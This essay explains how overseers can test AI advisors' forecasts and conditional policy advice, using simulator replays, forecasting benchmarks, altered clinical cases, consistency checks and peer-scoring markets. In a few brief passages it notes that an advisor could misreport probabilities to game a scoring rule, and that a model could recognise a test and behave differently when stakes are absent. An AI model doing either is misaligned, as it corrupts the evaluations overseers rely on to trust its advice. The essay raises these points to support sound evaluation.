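Randomised trials compare average outcomes across many cases, so they are little use for a decision that a government will make only once. If an AI system advises a government to sign an arms treaty unless a rival state deploys a new missile, a coin toss could decide whether ministers see the advice, but there would be only one outcome and nothing to compare it with.

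The mask rule falls in between, because many cities face the same choice. In the hundred invented cities, hospitals cancel operations in 40% of cities without the rule and 30% with it. By the formula above, detecting that difference would take about 700 cities, even if every city that saw the advice kept its rule and every other city dropped it. If seeing the advice changed only a quarter of the decisions, it would take nearly 12,000. Infections also spread between neighboring cities, so one city's decision would affect another's result.

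For the treaty, an overseer could run a trial on smaller decisions that the same officials make often, such as when to inspect a site or renew a contract. The trial would show whether the officials use the advisor sensibly, though skill with routine choices may not carry over to a treaty. Simulated crises can be more realistic, but their main weakness is that the rival is fictional.

The Kano design doesn't require a known outcome, so it would work for the treaty itself. Several teams of officials could each write a plan, read the AI system's advice and then write a second plan. People with better information than the teams, such as intelligence officers who know the rival's missile program, could rate the plans without knowing which came after the advice. This would show whether the advice changed anybody's mind and whether well-informed judges preferred the result. A control group that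 revised its plans without advice would show how much of the improvement came from thinking again. The choice of judges would matter a great deal, since in Kano the doctors who had only read the notes saw an improvement that the treating physicians did not.

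## Tests where the counterfactual answer is known

An overseer can use a computer simulation to see what would have happened under the other action. For example, the overseer can pause a simulated city in January and make two exact copies of it. The department keeps its mask rule in one copy and drops it in the other, and both run to March. Chance affects who infects whom, so the overseer repeats this many times with different random numbers. If hospitals cancel operations in 300 of 1,000 runs with the rule and 400 of 1,000 without it, the rule lowers the risk by about ten percentage points, give or take four.

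The AI advisor reads a description of the city in January and forecasts the outcome of each action without seeing any of the runs. The overseer can then score both forecasts against the runs. The advisor therefore gains nothing by steering the department towards the action that is easier to forecast, and nobody has to choose real policies at random to give it a reason to forecast honestly.

Replaying also removes most of the luck from the score. Suppose an event happens in 70% of the runs and the advisor gave it a 90% chance. In a single real winter, the advisor would get a Brier score of 0.01 or 0.81, depending on what happened. Over many runs, a forecast f of an event with true probability q has an expected score of

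(f − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second part, here 0.21, is the same for every forecaster. Subtracting it leaves the excess Brier score, here 0.04, which is zero only for a correct forecast. This subtraction is safe because q comes from the simulator and the advisor can't change it. Subtracting p(1 − p) instead, where p is the advisor's own forecast, would let the advisor improve its expected score by misreporting p, as an earlier section showed.

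### Rerunning history for intelligence analysts

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, used this idea to study people. Analysts who review a failure often conclude that a different method would have avoided it. IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* describes a program to test such claims and notes that little research existed on how often they are right.

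Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. Four teams competed, including one of 30 "superforecasters", who had scored in the top 2% for accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over a year, they answered 100 questions about four simulations, among them a pandemic and the strategy game *Civilization V*, which the computer played against itself. In one game, the Inca were by far the strongest power by turn 500. The forecasters read a 57-page report on the game and had to judge whether the Inca would still have dominated if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers could check the answer by rerunning the game without the river.

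The superforecasters could also run 50 practice games. Before reading anything about the Inca, Ezra Karger, then a PhD student in economics, counted how often each outcome occurred among the 300 civilizations in those games. His teammate Elaine Rich, a retired pharmacist, started by summarizing the report in about 200 words. They asked how much the river mattered only after these steps.

Quartz describes the superforecasters as successful. IARPA says that hundreds of people made predictions and that the program helped analysts answer such questions correctly, but its summary gives no scores, so it is hard to judge how accurate anyone was. The task was also closer to the overseer's than to the advisor's. The forecasters knew how the game had ended and had to work out only the alternative, like a committee reviewing the mask rule in March, whereas an advisor in January has to forecast both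 outcomes.

### A true fact about the future

Karger later helped build a test of this kind for language models. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on three simulators and replayed each saved world 1,000 times. One simulator was Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilizations compete. The researchers played eight games to turn 60, saved them, and ran each one repeatedly from there to turn 210.

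A model first read a report on a game at turn 60 and answered a question, such as whether two civilizations would agree to a cease-fire by turn 120. It was then given one true fact about turns 61 to 90, such as that a third civilization had gained at least four cities, and answered the question again. The correct second answer is the share of replays with a cease-fire, counting only the replays in which the fact held. Lee and colleagues used 400 question-and-fact pairs.

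This tests whether an advisor can revise a forecast after learning that an exception has occurred. Because a civilization that loses three cities may already have been weak, the test doesn't measure whether the advisor can predict the effect of causing that loss.

In 185 of the 400 pairs, the fact changed the true probability by more than five percentage points. In those pairs, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. Yet over all 400 pairs, the average excess Brier score was 0.002 worse for the revised forecasts than for the original ones, and only 7 of the 24 models improved.

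A model can be right about the direction of a change and still gain nothing if it misjudges the size. For example, if the true probability after the fact is 50% and the model moves from 40% to 60%, its estimate is still off by 10 percentage points.

| Revised forecast | Excess Brier score | Gain over keeping 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.0025 | +0.0075 |
| 60% | 0.0100 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.0625 | −0.0525 |

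Every revision in the table goes in the right direction, but a revision helps only if it covers less than twice the distance to the right answer. Lee and colleagues found that the size of the revisions varied widely between kinds of question, and that the models did not generally move too far or too little. The models did worst in the 56 pairs where the link was most mechanical because the fact concerned the same quantity as the question. For example, a model learned that a civilization had lost three cities and had to forecast its number of cities. Revising made the score worse by 0.053 on average in those pairs and improved it by 0.006 in the other 344.

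A revision can raise the excess score because it is the wrong size or because the starting forecast was poor. If a fact raises the true probability from 30% to 40% and the model moves from 60% to 70%, the revision is the right size, but the excess score is 0.09, when it would have been 0.04 had the model stayed at 60%. A comparison with two forecasts that ignore the revealed fact suggests that the models' starting forecasts were poor.

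| Forecast | Excess Brier score | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Models, after learning the fact (average) | 0.119 | 34 points |
| Frequency of similar events in the other games | 0.064 | 25 points |
| True probability before the fact | 0.015 | 12 points |

No model predicted better than the frequency in the other games. That comparison is somewhat harsh because the models had not seen those games, while Karger's team had 50 practice games to count from. Some of the models' error was also unavoidable, because they read only a report, while the replays started from the complete saved game.

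Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning setting wherever they could control it, so the results describe answers given with little reasoning. They also tested seven models one setting higher, on 200 Freeciv questions that had no revealed facts. Five improved, but only slightly, and all seven still did worse than a forecaster who always answered 50%. More reasoning might help a model judge how much a fact matters, but this small check gives little reason to expect a large improvement.

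An advisor needs to know the size of a change before writing an "unless". Suppose keeping the mask rule scores 10 points higher than dropping it on the total that the department and the committee agreed on, and a vaccine would reduce this advantage. If the vaccine reduces it by 4 points, the department should still keep the rule, and the vaccine doesn't belong in the advice. If it reduces the advantage by 14, the department should drop the rule. An advisor that knows only that vaccines make masks less useful can't tell which case applies.

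### A vaccine on day 21

In the Freeciv test, the models were told what had happened. In another part of ForecastBench-Sim, they had to forecast the result of an intervention. This part used Starsim, which simulates the spread of a disease through a region of 5,000 people. Lee and colleagues set up four regions, in which each infected person would at first infect between about 1.8 and 3.9 others. The models received the figures for the first 20 days and forecast how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 and by day 60. In some versions, the prompt added that on day 21, 25%, 50% or 90% of the population would receive a vaccine that cuts the chance of infection at each exposure by 95%.

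The models gave a range of percentiles for each question. Their scores are again measured from the best possible forecast, so zero is perfect. A score of 1 means an avoidable error of roughly 200 people at day 40 or 300 at day 60.

| Forecasts under vaccination | Score |
|---|---|
| Models, 25% vaccinated | 1.08 |
| Models, 50% vaccinated | 0.69 |
| Models, 90% vaccinated | 0.34 |
| Typical growth in the other regions, ignoring the vaccine (all three levels) | 2.86 |

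All 23 models that answered every question beat the forecast that ignored the vaccine. Lee and colleagues also reused each model's no-vaccine forecast as a forecast with the vaccine, and 22 of the 23 models beat that too. The models therefore took the intervention into account. The improvement at higher coverage is probably weak evidence of skill, because there are few infections left to misjudge when 90% of people are vaccinated.

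Ignoring a vaccine is a low standard to beat. For the questions without a vaccine, Lee and colleagues set a higher one by putting the numbers in the report into textbook epidemic equations, which scored 0.414. Only 7 of the 24 models did better, mostly the more capable ones. Missing information can't explain this, since the models had everything the equations used. This suggests that a health department should ask the advisor to run an epidemic model instead of forecasting from its general knowledge.

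Lee and colleagues note that these scores don't isolate the vaccine's effect. As with the re-run projections, a model can forecast the vaccinated region perfectly and still be wrong about how many infections the vaccine prevents. But the simulator produces outcomes both with and without the vaccine, so an overseer can directly score the model's estimate of the difference.

### Placebo conditions and unfamiliar interventions

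A model might change its forecast just because a question contains the word "if". In June, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) described a pilot version of the benchmark that included a check for this. The researchers edited saved Freeciv games so that one civilization became a republic or received 500 extra gold, and told the models about the change. As a placebo, they also gave one model, Claude Opus 4.5, questions with conditional wording but no real change to the game.

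The model's Brier score was 0.169 with ordinary questions and 0.165 with the placebo, but 0.360 when the condition was a real change to a republic. Lower scores are better, so the rise to 0.360 doesn't show skill, but the contrast with the placebo shows that the model responded to the content of the condition and not merely to its form. All nine models in the pilot scored better on average when told about the interventions, by 0.013 to 0.062. But the pilot scored each forecast against a single run of the game, so luck affected its results more than those of the later version.

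Exceptions often describe situations that nobody has seen recently, and models handle such situations much worse. *WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks to build 37,665 forecasting tasks. In each task, a model receives a history of how a quantity, such as the load on a computer, responded when an operator changed one or more settings. It then forecasts the response to another change, which either repeats an earlier one or goes beyond anything in the history.

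Ashok and colleagues measured skill as the improvement over a forecast that repeats the last value. Skill ranged from 48% to 85% when the change repeated an earlier one, and from −7% to 50% when it was new. Simple statistical methods lost the most skill, with linear regression falling from 49% to −7%. The language models kept an advantage, and every kind of model did better on new changes when given more past changes. New changes were harder to forecast when they involved several settings.

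These conditions were easier than those of real policy, because Ashok and colleagues designed the links between settings and results so that, within the range they tested, a larger change never reversed the direction of the effect. With real exceptions, a larger change can reverse it. For example, people might accept a mask rule for eight weeks but resent it so much after twenty that they stop taking other precautions. An advisor's record in ordinary winters is therefore weak evidence about its forecast for a winter with an entirely new variant.

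### Policies with published effects

Economists have estimated the effects of many real policies, using randomised trials or comparisons that come close to them. An overseer can ask an AI system to predict these effects and check its predictions against the estimates. The estimates are less certain than a simulator's answers, but they concern real people.

He (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong*, collected 40 such policies and asked four language models about them. Some of the policies' effects are what most people would expect, such as people using more healthcare after the US program Medicaid expanded. Others are counterintuitive. For instance, when daycare centers started fining parents for picking up their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for.

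For 26 of the policies, the models had to choose between an increase, a decrease and no significant change, so guessing would be right a third of the time. The models were about equally accurate on obvious effects (68.2%) and counterintuitive ones (69%), but a difference between the two appears when the results are separated by the wording of the prompt.

| Prompt | All 26 policies | The 8 counterintuitive ones |
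|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72% | 70% |
| Think step by step | 93.1% | 83.8% |
| List causes and confounders in a set format | 94% | 85% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Analysts agree that the policy had no effect (invented) | 34.2% | 41.6% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy by 26.7 percentage points for obvious effects but only 13.8 points for counterintuitive ones. He concludes that the reasoning often starts from an intuition and only partly corrects it. That is plausible, but the comparison rests on eight counterintuitive policies. The study's 8,000 answers don't make up for this small number, because they come from asking the same 40 questions repeatedly, and the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. Also, three people who independently classified the policies agreed only modestly about which effects were intuitive.

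The effect of the prompt is much larger and matters more to an overseer. A model that gets 93% of answers right when it reasons step by step gets about a third right when somebody tells it that experts found no effect. Officials who ask for advice often mention what their colleagues think, so an overseer should test an advisor with the kind of messages it will receive in use. The models also differed a lot. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% of its answers about the eight counterintuitive policies right, and GPT-4.1 got 43.2% right.

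A model may have memorized the published result. He chose well-known studies that were probably in the models' training data, and argues that the models weren't relying on memorized results because they did no better on studies with more citations. Their accuracy on the famous daycare study was only 39%. But all 40 studies were well known, so citation counts may not separate the studies a model has memorized from those it hasn't. The test would be stronger with studies published after the models' training ended.

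Some of the published answers may also be wrong. The hardest question concerned laws that let people carry concealed handguns, which He counts as increasing violent crime while acknowledging that researchers still debate the effect. A model that disagrees with the official answer loses a point whether it reasoned badly or reached the same conclusion as researchers who dispute that answer.

### Rule changes on a fact-checking platform

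Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, lets users attach corrections to misleading posts, and it has changed the rules several times. In May 2025, for example, it began paying 5 to 50 yuan for some approved corrections. In *No Note Is an Island*, Fan, Han and colleagues (2026) turned five of these changes into 40 forecasting questions. Each asks whether a measure, such as the number of corrections submitted, rose, fell or stayed within 20% of what it would have been without the change, either in the first two weeks after it or in the second and third months.

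| Forecaster | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 | 51.7% |
| 12 people (average) | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.6 | 39.2% |

The best model did clearly better than the average person here. But the 40 questions come from only five rule changes, and answers about the same change are likely to be right or wrong together. The human figure is also an average of individual scores, and a group that pooled its forecasts might have done better.

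Nobody observed what would have happened without the changes, so Fan and colleagues estimated it by projecting earlier activity forward. They say their results don't show what the policies caused. Suppose the projection is 100 corrections a day and users submit 125. The official answer is "increase", even if a scandal in the news accounts for 20 of the extra 25 corrections and the rule for only 5. A forecaster who understood the rule perfectly would then get the question wrong. Fan and colleagues also couldn't confirm when one of the five changes took effect.

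They also had models set the parameters of a simulation that forecast activity day by day. The forecasts hardly followed the actual rises and falls in activity, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.16. As in Freeciv, the direction was easier to get right. These forecasts might help a platform predict whether payments will attract more corrections, but they would not help it decide how many reviewers to hire.

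### From simulated worlds to a real city

A simulator gives correct answers about the simulated world, so an advisor can lose points for accounting for real effects that the simulator leaves out. In Starsim, people don't change their behavior during an epidemic. If real people meet more often after a vaccination campaign, an advisor that accounts for this will forecast a real city well and the simulated one badly. Lee and colleagues told the models that behavior was fixed, so the test was fair. But it measured how well a model works out the consequences of stated rules, and an advisor wouldn't be given such rules for a real city.

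The gap is wider for strategy. Lee, Merrill and Karger point out that Freeciv's opponents follow fixed rules, so skill at forecasting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt. A government that signs an arms treaty, for example, faces a rival that may look for ways around it.

Some evidence suggests that weaknesses found in simulated tests also appear with real data. Lee and colleagues found that in Freeciv, the models set the upper end of their forecasts too low. A quantity should exceed a forecaster's 75th percentile at most 25% of the time, but in the longest-range forecasts it did so 55.8% of the time. They then gave models historical data on measles in American states from 1928 to 1962, and the true figure 20 weeks ahead exceeded the 75th percentile 82.3% of the time. The real epidemic projections discussed earlier were also overconfident.

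Models that did well in the simulations also tended to do well on two of three benchmarks made from real events, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.86. The correlation with the third was only 0.37. Much of this may reflect general ability, because none of the three correlations was statistically clear once Lee and colleagues controlled for how capable each model was. All of these comparisons concern ordinary forecasts. No one has tested whether a model that is good at forecasting simulated vaccinations is also good at forecasting real ones.

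A model can't have memorized a simulated world if researchers generate a new game for every test, although it may have read the rules of a well-known simulator. But a model can easily recognize a simulated question as a test. The Starsim prompts, for example, began by naming the benchmark. An AI system that behaves differently when nothing is at stake could get an excellent score that reveals little about the advice it would give a real department.

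None of these tests required anyone to recommend an action. *Forecasts and decisions* (Popper, Lempert and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes forecasting from helping people decide, and an advisor can do one well and the other badly. Suppose the true chance that the city's hospitals avoid cancelling operations is 70% with the mask rule and 60% without it, and that the department cares only about this.

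| | With the rule | Without the rule | Total excess Brier score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 60% | 0 | Keep |
| Advisor A | 45% | 25% | 0.185 | Keep |
| Advisor B | 64% | 66% | 0.007 | Drop |

Advisor B forecasts far more accurately but recommends the wrong action, which does ten percentage points worse than the right one. Advisor A's forecasts are much too pessimistic for both actions, but it ranks them correctly. An overseer with a simulator can measure the loss from a wrong recommendation directly, by running the recommended action and the alternatives and comparing the results.

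The same method works for a whole conditional recommendation. The overseer gives the simulated department an instruction that covers every week, including what to do when the exception occurs, and compares it with other instructions. In this invented example, the score combines hospital admissions and the burden of the rule, averaged over 1,000 runs, and lower is better.

| Instruction | Average cost |
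|---|---|
| Drop the rule now | 120 |
| Keep the rule for all eight weeks | 100 |
| Keep it until weekly admissions fall below 200, then drop it | 92 |
| Keep it until weekly admissions fall below 150, then drop it | 88 |

Here the exception is worth 8 points compared with keeping the rule throughout, but the advisor set the threshold too high, which loses 4 points. Masks themselves lower admissions, but each run includes that effect, so it doesn't change the comparison.

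Rare exceptions are also much easier to study in a simulation than in a clinical trial, where testing an exception that applies to 1% of patients could require 460,000 people. If a new variant appears in 1% of the simulated winters, the overseer can save one of those winters at the moment the variant arrives and replay it 1,000 times with each action. Saving several would be better, since a single winter may be unusual.

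The figures in the table are only as accurate as the simulator's assumptions about masks. If its builders overestimated how well masks work, an advisor with the same mistaken belief will get a high score. An overseer can guard against this by repeating the test with simulators built on different assumptions and checking whether the same recommendation does best in most of them. If the best threshold is 150 in one simulator and 250 in another, the test can't show which exception the advisor should have given, but it does show which assumption the department needs to investigate before it acts.

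## Tests that need no outcome

A committee that has to decide in January whether to trust the AI system's advice can't wait for the results in March, and it may have no simulator it trusts. But it can change the facts in the briefing and see whether the advice changes, check whether the system's forecasts are consistent with each other, or ask other forecasters and experts. It can run all these tests before the department acts, but none of them shows directly whether the advice would work.

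### Changing one fact in the case

Some cancer drugs target HER2, a protein that certain tumors produce in excess. A doctor who recommends one of these drugs should withdraw the recommendation if the patient's tumor turns out to be HER2-negative. In *Counterfactual Evaluation Reveals Hidden Capability Profiles in Clinical LLMs and Agents*, Turk (2026) tests language models for the same behavior, using 224 cases from tumor boards, the meetings where specialists agree on a patient's treatment.

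Turk wrote 12 kinds of change to a patient's record and fixed in advance which patients each one applied to, how the recommendation should change and how to score the result. Fixing the expected change in advance matters because almost any change in a recommendation can sound reasonable afterwards. In the HER2 test, a program replaces "HER2-positive" with "HER2-negative" in the record. The model scores 1 if it drops every HER2 drug, 0.5 if it drops some or only hedges in its explanation, and 0 if it keeps them all. A second language model assigns the score by comparing the recommendations before and after the change. The Causal Sensitivity Score is the average over all cases.

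The table compares this score with a more common one, which measures how well a model's recommendations for the original cases match the specialists'.

| Model | Match with specialists | Causal Sensitivity Score | Score on surgery changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.082 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.083 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.039 |
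| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.142 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.172 |

Grok 4.20 matched the specialists least but responded best to changed facts. So a high Causal Sensitivity Score shows that a model's recommendations depend on the right facts, but not that its original recommendations were good. The two rankings are nearly opposite, though with only six models this could easily be chance.

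Models did best when the record was altered to show that an earlier treatment had failed, scoring between 0.58 and 0.87. They did worst when the program added or removed an operation. Turk calls this a universal safety blind spot, which seems too strong. Three medical professionals checked 100 of the results, and at least one of them flagged 29 of the 49 surgery cases as medically incoherent. In some, the program had given a curative operation to a patient whose cancer had already spread. In others, it may have deleted the operation but left "post-op" in the notes. A model that sensibly discounts such a record scores 0. Turk replies that the low scores persist in the coherent cases, but there are only 20 of those, spread over six models.

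Turk also repeated 100 of the surgery tests, this time requiring the models to look up each section of the record themselves. Five of the six models improved, by 2.5 to 20.3 percentage points. The sixth, GPT-5.4, read the same sections as the others but did no better than before, which suggests it found the changed fact and didn't use it.

### Making the exception true

An overseer can test an "unless" in the same way, by giving the AI system a case where the exception has clearly happened. For the mask rule, the committee would give the system the January briefing again with weekly admissions changed to 150. The system should now advise dropping the rule if "unless" has its strong reading, but its original advice doesn't cover this case on the if-not reading. The committee therefore has to settle which reading applies first.

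| Change to the briefing | Expected advice | What any other answer suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions are 150 | Drop the rule | The system ignores its own exception |
| Admissions are 205, then 195 | Keep, then drop | The real threshold isn't 200 |
| The city has a different name | Same as before | The advice depends on something irrelevant |
| A new variant makes masks useless | Same as before, if the list of exceptions was complete | The system left out an exception |

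The last row can expose a gap in the advice before anyone relies on it. If the system outputs "drop the rule" as soon as somebody mentions the variant, its advice could have included that exception in January.

The committee should use a fresh session that doesn't contain the original advice. Otherwise the system can pass by applying the rule it has just written. Suppose in fresh sessions it still recommends masks at 190, 170 and 150 admissions and drops them only at 120. The original advice set the threshold at 200, but the threshold the system acts on is between 120 and 150. The department should find out why they differ before following either one.

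The surgery cases show how such a test can go wrong. If the briefing puts admissions at 150 but still describes overflowing wards, the system may be right to keep the rule. Someone who knows the hospitals should read the altered briefings before they are given to the system.

These tests cost almost nothing, even for exceptions so rare that a clinical trial would need hundreds of thousands of patients. Passing them shows that the system recognizes its exception when the exception is obvious and responds as it said it would, but not that 200 was a sensible threshold or that the system would correctly handle a weekly figure of 198 that the hospitals might later correct.

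### Forecasts that have to fit together

Suppose the AI system gives a 20% chance that a new variant spreads this winter. It adds that if the department keeps its mask rule, hospitals have a 50% chance of getting through without cancelling operations if the variant spreads and an 80% chance if it doesn't. Its overall forecast for hospitals under the rule then has to be

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.74

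This is the law of total probability. If the system gives 64% instead, at least one of its four numbers is wrong, and the committee knows this in January.

The profit of an imaginary bettor who trades at the system's own odds measures the size of the mistake. The bettor pays 64 cents for a share that pays $1 if the hospitals cope. They also sell two such shares, one for 50 cents on the condition that the variant spreads and one for 80 cents on the condition that it doesn't. If a share's condition fails, that sale is cancelled and the price refunded. They also pay 6 cents for three-tenths of a share that pays $1 if the variant spreads. The table shows the profit in cents.

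| What happens | Hospitals cope (bought) | Cope if variant (sold) | Cope if no variant (sold) | Variant spreads (bought) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant, hospitals cope | +36 | −50 | 0 | +24 | +10 |
| Variant, hospitals cancel | −64 | +50 | 0 | +24 | +10 |
| No variant, hospitals cope | +36 | 0 | −20 | −6 | +10 |
| No variant, hospitals cancel | −64 | 0 | +80 | −6 | +10 |

Whatever happens, the bettor makes 10 cents, the difference between 74 and 64. A set of bets like this is called a Dutch book. De Finetti proved that a forecaster is safe from Dutch books exactly when all its probabilities could belong to a single probability distribution.

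*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) measures inconsistency by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar measure that penalizes mistakes more heavily when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. It counts a check as failed if the violation is at least as bad as giving an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance.

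### How consistent language models are

The best models now come close to obeying the law of total probability. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven models on problems such as whether a factory will close, given reports from sources that may be careful or careless. Each model gave every probability in a separate session. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points from what its other answers implied, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. The least consistent model, Claude Haiku 5.5, had a gap more than four times that of GPT-6.1 Sol, measured in log-odds. In four of the models, part of the inconsistency remained however Potash worded the question, so averaging repeated answers wouldn't remove it. Models that reasoned at greater length weren't more consistent.

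Potash also asked what would happen if somebody imposed an action, such as charging every battery slowly. The models nearly always got this right. In one exception, DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 67%, the success rate among batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, although its own component forecasts implied the correct answer, 60.5%. This is the same mistake as treating the 42% cancellation rate in cities that kept their mask rules as the effect of keeping them.

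The check caught DeepSeek's mistake because Potash weighted the component forecasts by how common each kind of battery was overall. An overseer who used the wrong weights would have missed it. For example, 80% of the invented cities that kept their rules faced a severe wave. Weighting by that share gives 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%, which matches the misleading forecast. To check a forecast of what keeping the rule would do, the overseer has to use the share of all cities that face a severe wave, which is half. This gives the correct forecast, 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 10% = 30%.

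Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models for the chance that a stock's return the next day would fall in various ranges. A bettor could exploit inconsistencies in a model's answers for a guaranteed profit, which ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Irrelevant remarks made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent, especially a gut feeling that the probability was about 70% and a comment that the person asking felt optimistic. When the model saw all 14 questions together, its inconsistency almost disappeared. An overseer should therefore ask each question in a separate session, because a model that sees them all can make its probabilities add up without forecasting any better.

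### Whether consistent forecasts are accurate

Models that contradict themselves less tend to forecast better. Across Andrews and Sarkar's 15 models, rankings by consistency and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Potash found a weaker link across the answers of a single model, with correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with a large gap between two routes to the same probability had two to five times the error of answers with almost none. This is partly arithmetic, because when the two routes disagree, at least one must be wrong, though the gap doesn't show which. When Gemini 3.8 Flash contradicted itself, its direct answer was usually the worse one, while for Claude Haiku 5.5 it was usually the answer built from the pieces.

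How well consistency predicts accuracy also depends on the check. Paleka and colleagues tried ten checks on two sets of questions, using models from 2024. The most predictive one tested whether the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both. Violations of this rule had correlations of 0.92 and 0.71 with the models' Brier scores, while violations of the law of total probability had correlations of only 0.20 and −0.11. General ability probably explains some of the relationship between consistency and accuracy, since scores on a standard exam for language models also correlated with forecasting accuracy, at 0.55 and 0.38. Consistency therefore seems more useful for finding an advisor's doubtful answers than for choosing between advisors.

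Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts until they passed a consistency check, but this didn't reliably make them more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues had more success in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), where they trained a small model to read the reasoning behind a set of related forecasts and revise those forecasts together. They tested it on 1,587 questions that GPT-5.1 had answered using web searches.

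| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations (probabilities that should add up to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Smallest adjustment that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Lower is better in both columns. The last method removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. When Yuan and colleagues hid the reasoning from their trained model, most of its advantage also disappeared, and the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. Their checks didn't include conditional forecasts, so the method might do better or worse on advice that contains an "unless".

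Better accuracy may lead to consistency more reliably than the reverse. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes research in which training a model on the outcomes of its forecasts also reduced its consistency violations, even though consistency was not a training goal.

These checks can prove that something is wrong with a set of forecasts, but passing them shows only that the numbers could all be true at once. A forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes several of them, and Andrews and Sarkar point out that one who is certain of a single absurd outcome passes them all. If the AI system has greatly overestimated how well masks work, its forecasts with and without the rule can still be consistent with each other.

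### Paying forecasters to agree

An overseer who has no outcome to check can score forecasters against one another. In reciprocal scoring, two panels work separately, and each member is rewarded for predicting the other panel's median answer. The committee could ask both panels how likely the hospitals would have been to cope if the department had dropped its rule. No one will ever observe that outcome, but the committee can score the members as soon as both panels have answered. A member who expects the other panel to be careful and equally well informed has no better strategy than to give an honest estimate.

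The incentive to answer honestly fails when one panelist knows more than the rest. Suppose a panelist has seen unpublished hospital figures that point to 50%, but expects the other panel to say 70%. That panelist expects a penalty of (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04 for answering 50% and none for answering 70%. If the panelist answers 70%, the overseer loses the information it most needs.

Self-resolving markets use the same idea with a single group. Traders bet on a question, the market closes at a time nobody knows in advance, and traders profit if they moved the price towards its closing level. John Maynard Keynes worried that ordinary stock markets work like this, with investors guessing what average opinion expects average opinion to be. But Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) suggest in *Self-resolving information markets* that traders will bet as if the real answer were going to settle the market,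 because the question itself is the only thing they can count on each other to notice.

They tested this with six people over ten rounds. In each round, the traders saw balls drawn from an urn and bet on the share that were black. Three traders, chosen at random, used an ordinary market, which was settled by the true share. The other three used a self-resolving market, which was settled by its own closing price. The typical error was 18 percentage points in the ordinary markets and 11 in the self-resolving ones. That difference comes from a single round, in which the true share was 28%, the ordinary market closed at 72% and the self-resolving one closed at 24%. Without that round, both had a typical error of about 12 points.

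So traders can behave similarly in the two kinds of market, but the experiment made this easy. Traders read in the instructions that the closing price represented the market's judgment of the true probability, and in interviews two days later only four of the six clearly explained how the two markets differed. Nobody tried to manipulate the price. The draws from the urn were fair, so traders had no false belief to share. But people who bet on mask rules read the same newspapers. If they all overestimate how well masks work, the price will settle on that mistake and the market will pay them for it.

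Later designs give traders a firmer reason to be honest. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that has a fixed chance of ending after each report and pays earlier traders according to how well they predicted the last report. The last trader has seen all the earlier reports and should be the best informed. But *Carroll Mechanisms* (Brown and McCormick, 2026) concludes that self-resolving markets are truthful only if traders share a common prior, meaning that they would all believe the same thing given the same evidence. People who argue about mask rules often disagree about more than the evidence, so they may not share a common prior.

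Hossain and colleagues propose settling the market with evidence that the traders submit. This suits their main example, deciding which of two language models is better at a task, because traders can submit test questions and see which model answers them. It would help less with the mask rule, since nobody can observe the winter without masks.

### When agreement means little

How much agreement should reassure an overseer depends on whether the advisors could have made the same mistake. Suppose each of five advisors is right 70% of the time about whether to keep a mask rule, and all five say "keep". If their mistakes are independent, they are right with a probability of

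0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 99%

If the five are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, the probability is still 70%. The overseer sees the same five answers in both cases. Advisors from different companies may be closer to copies than they look, because they learn from much of the same text.

In Turk's study, two language models graded the same recommendations, and their agreement beyond chance was between 0.61 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect. On a sample of 100, their grades' agreement with the majority of three medical professionals was 0.46. The professionals didn't agree much better among themselves, at 0.40 to 0.72, so the gap may come partly from the difficulty of the cases. Even so, an overseer who had checked one AI judge only against the other would have trusted both too much.

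### Asking experts, or an AI judge, which advice is better

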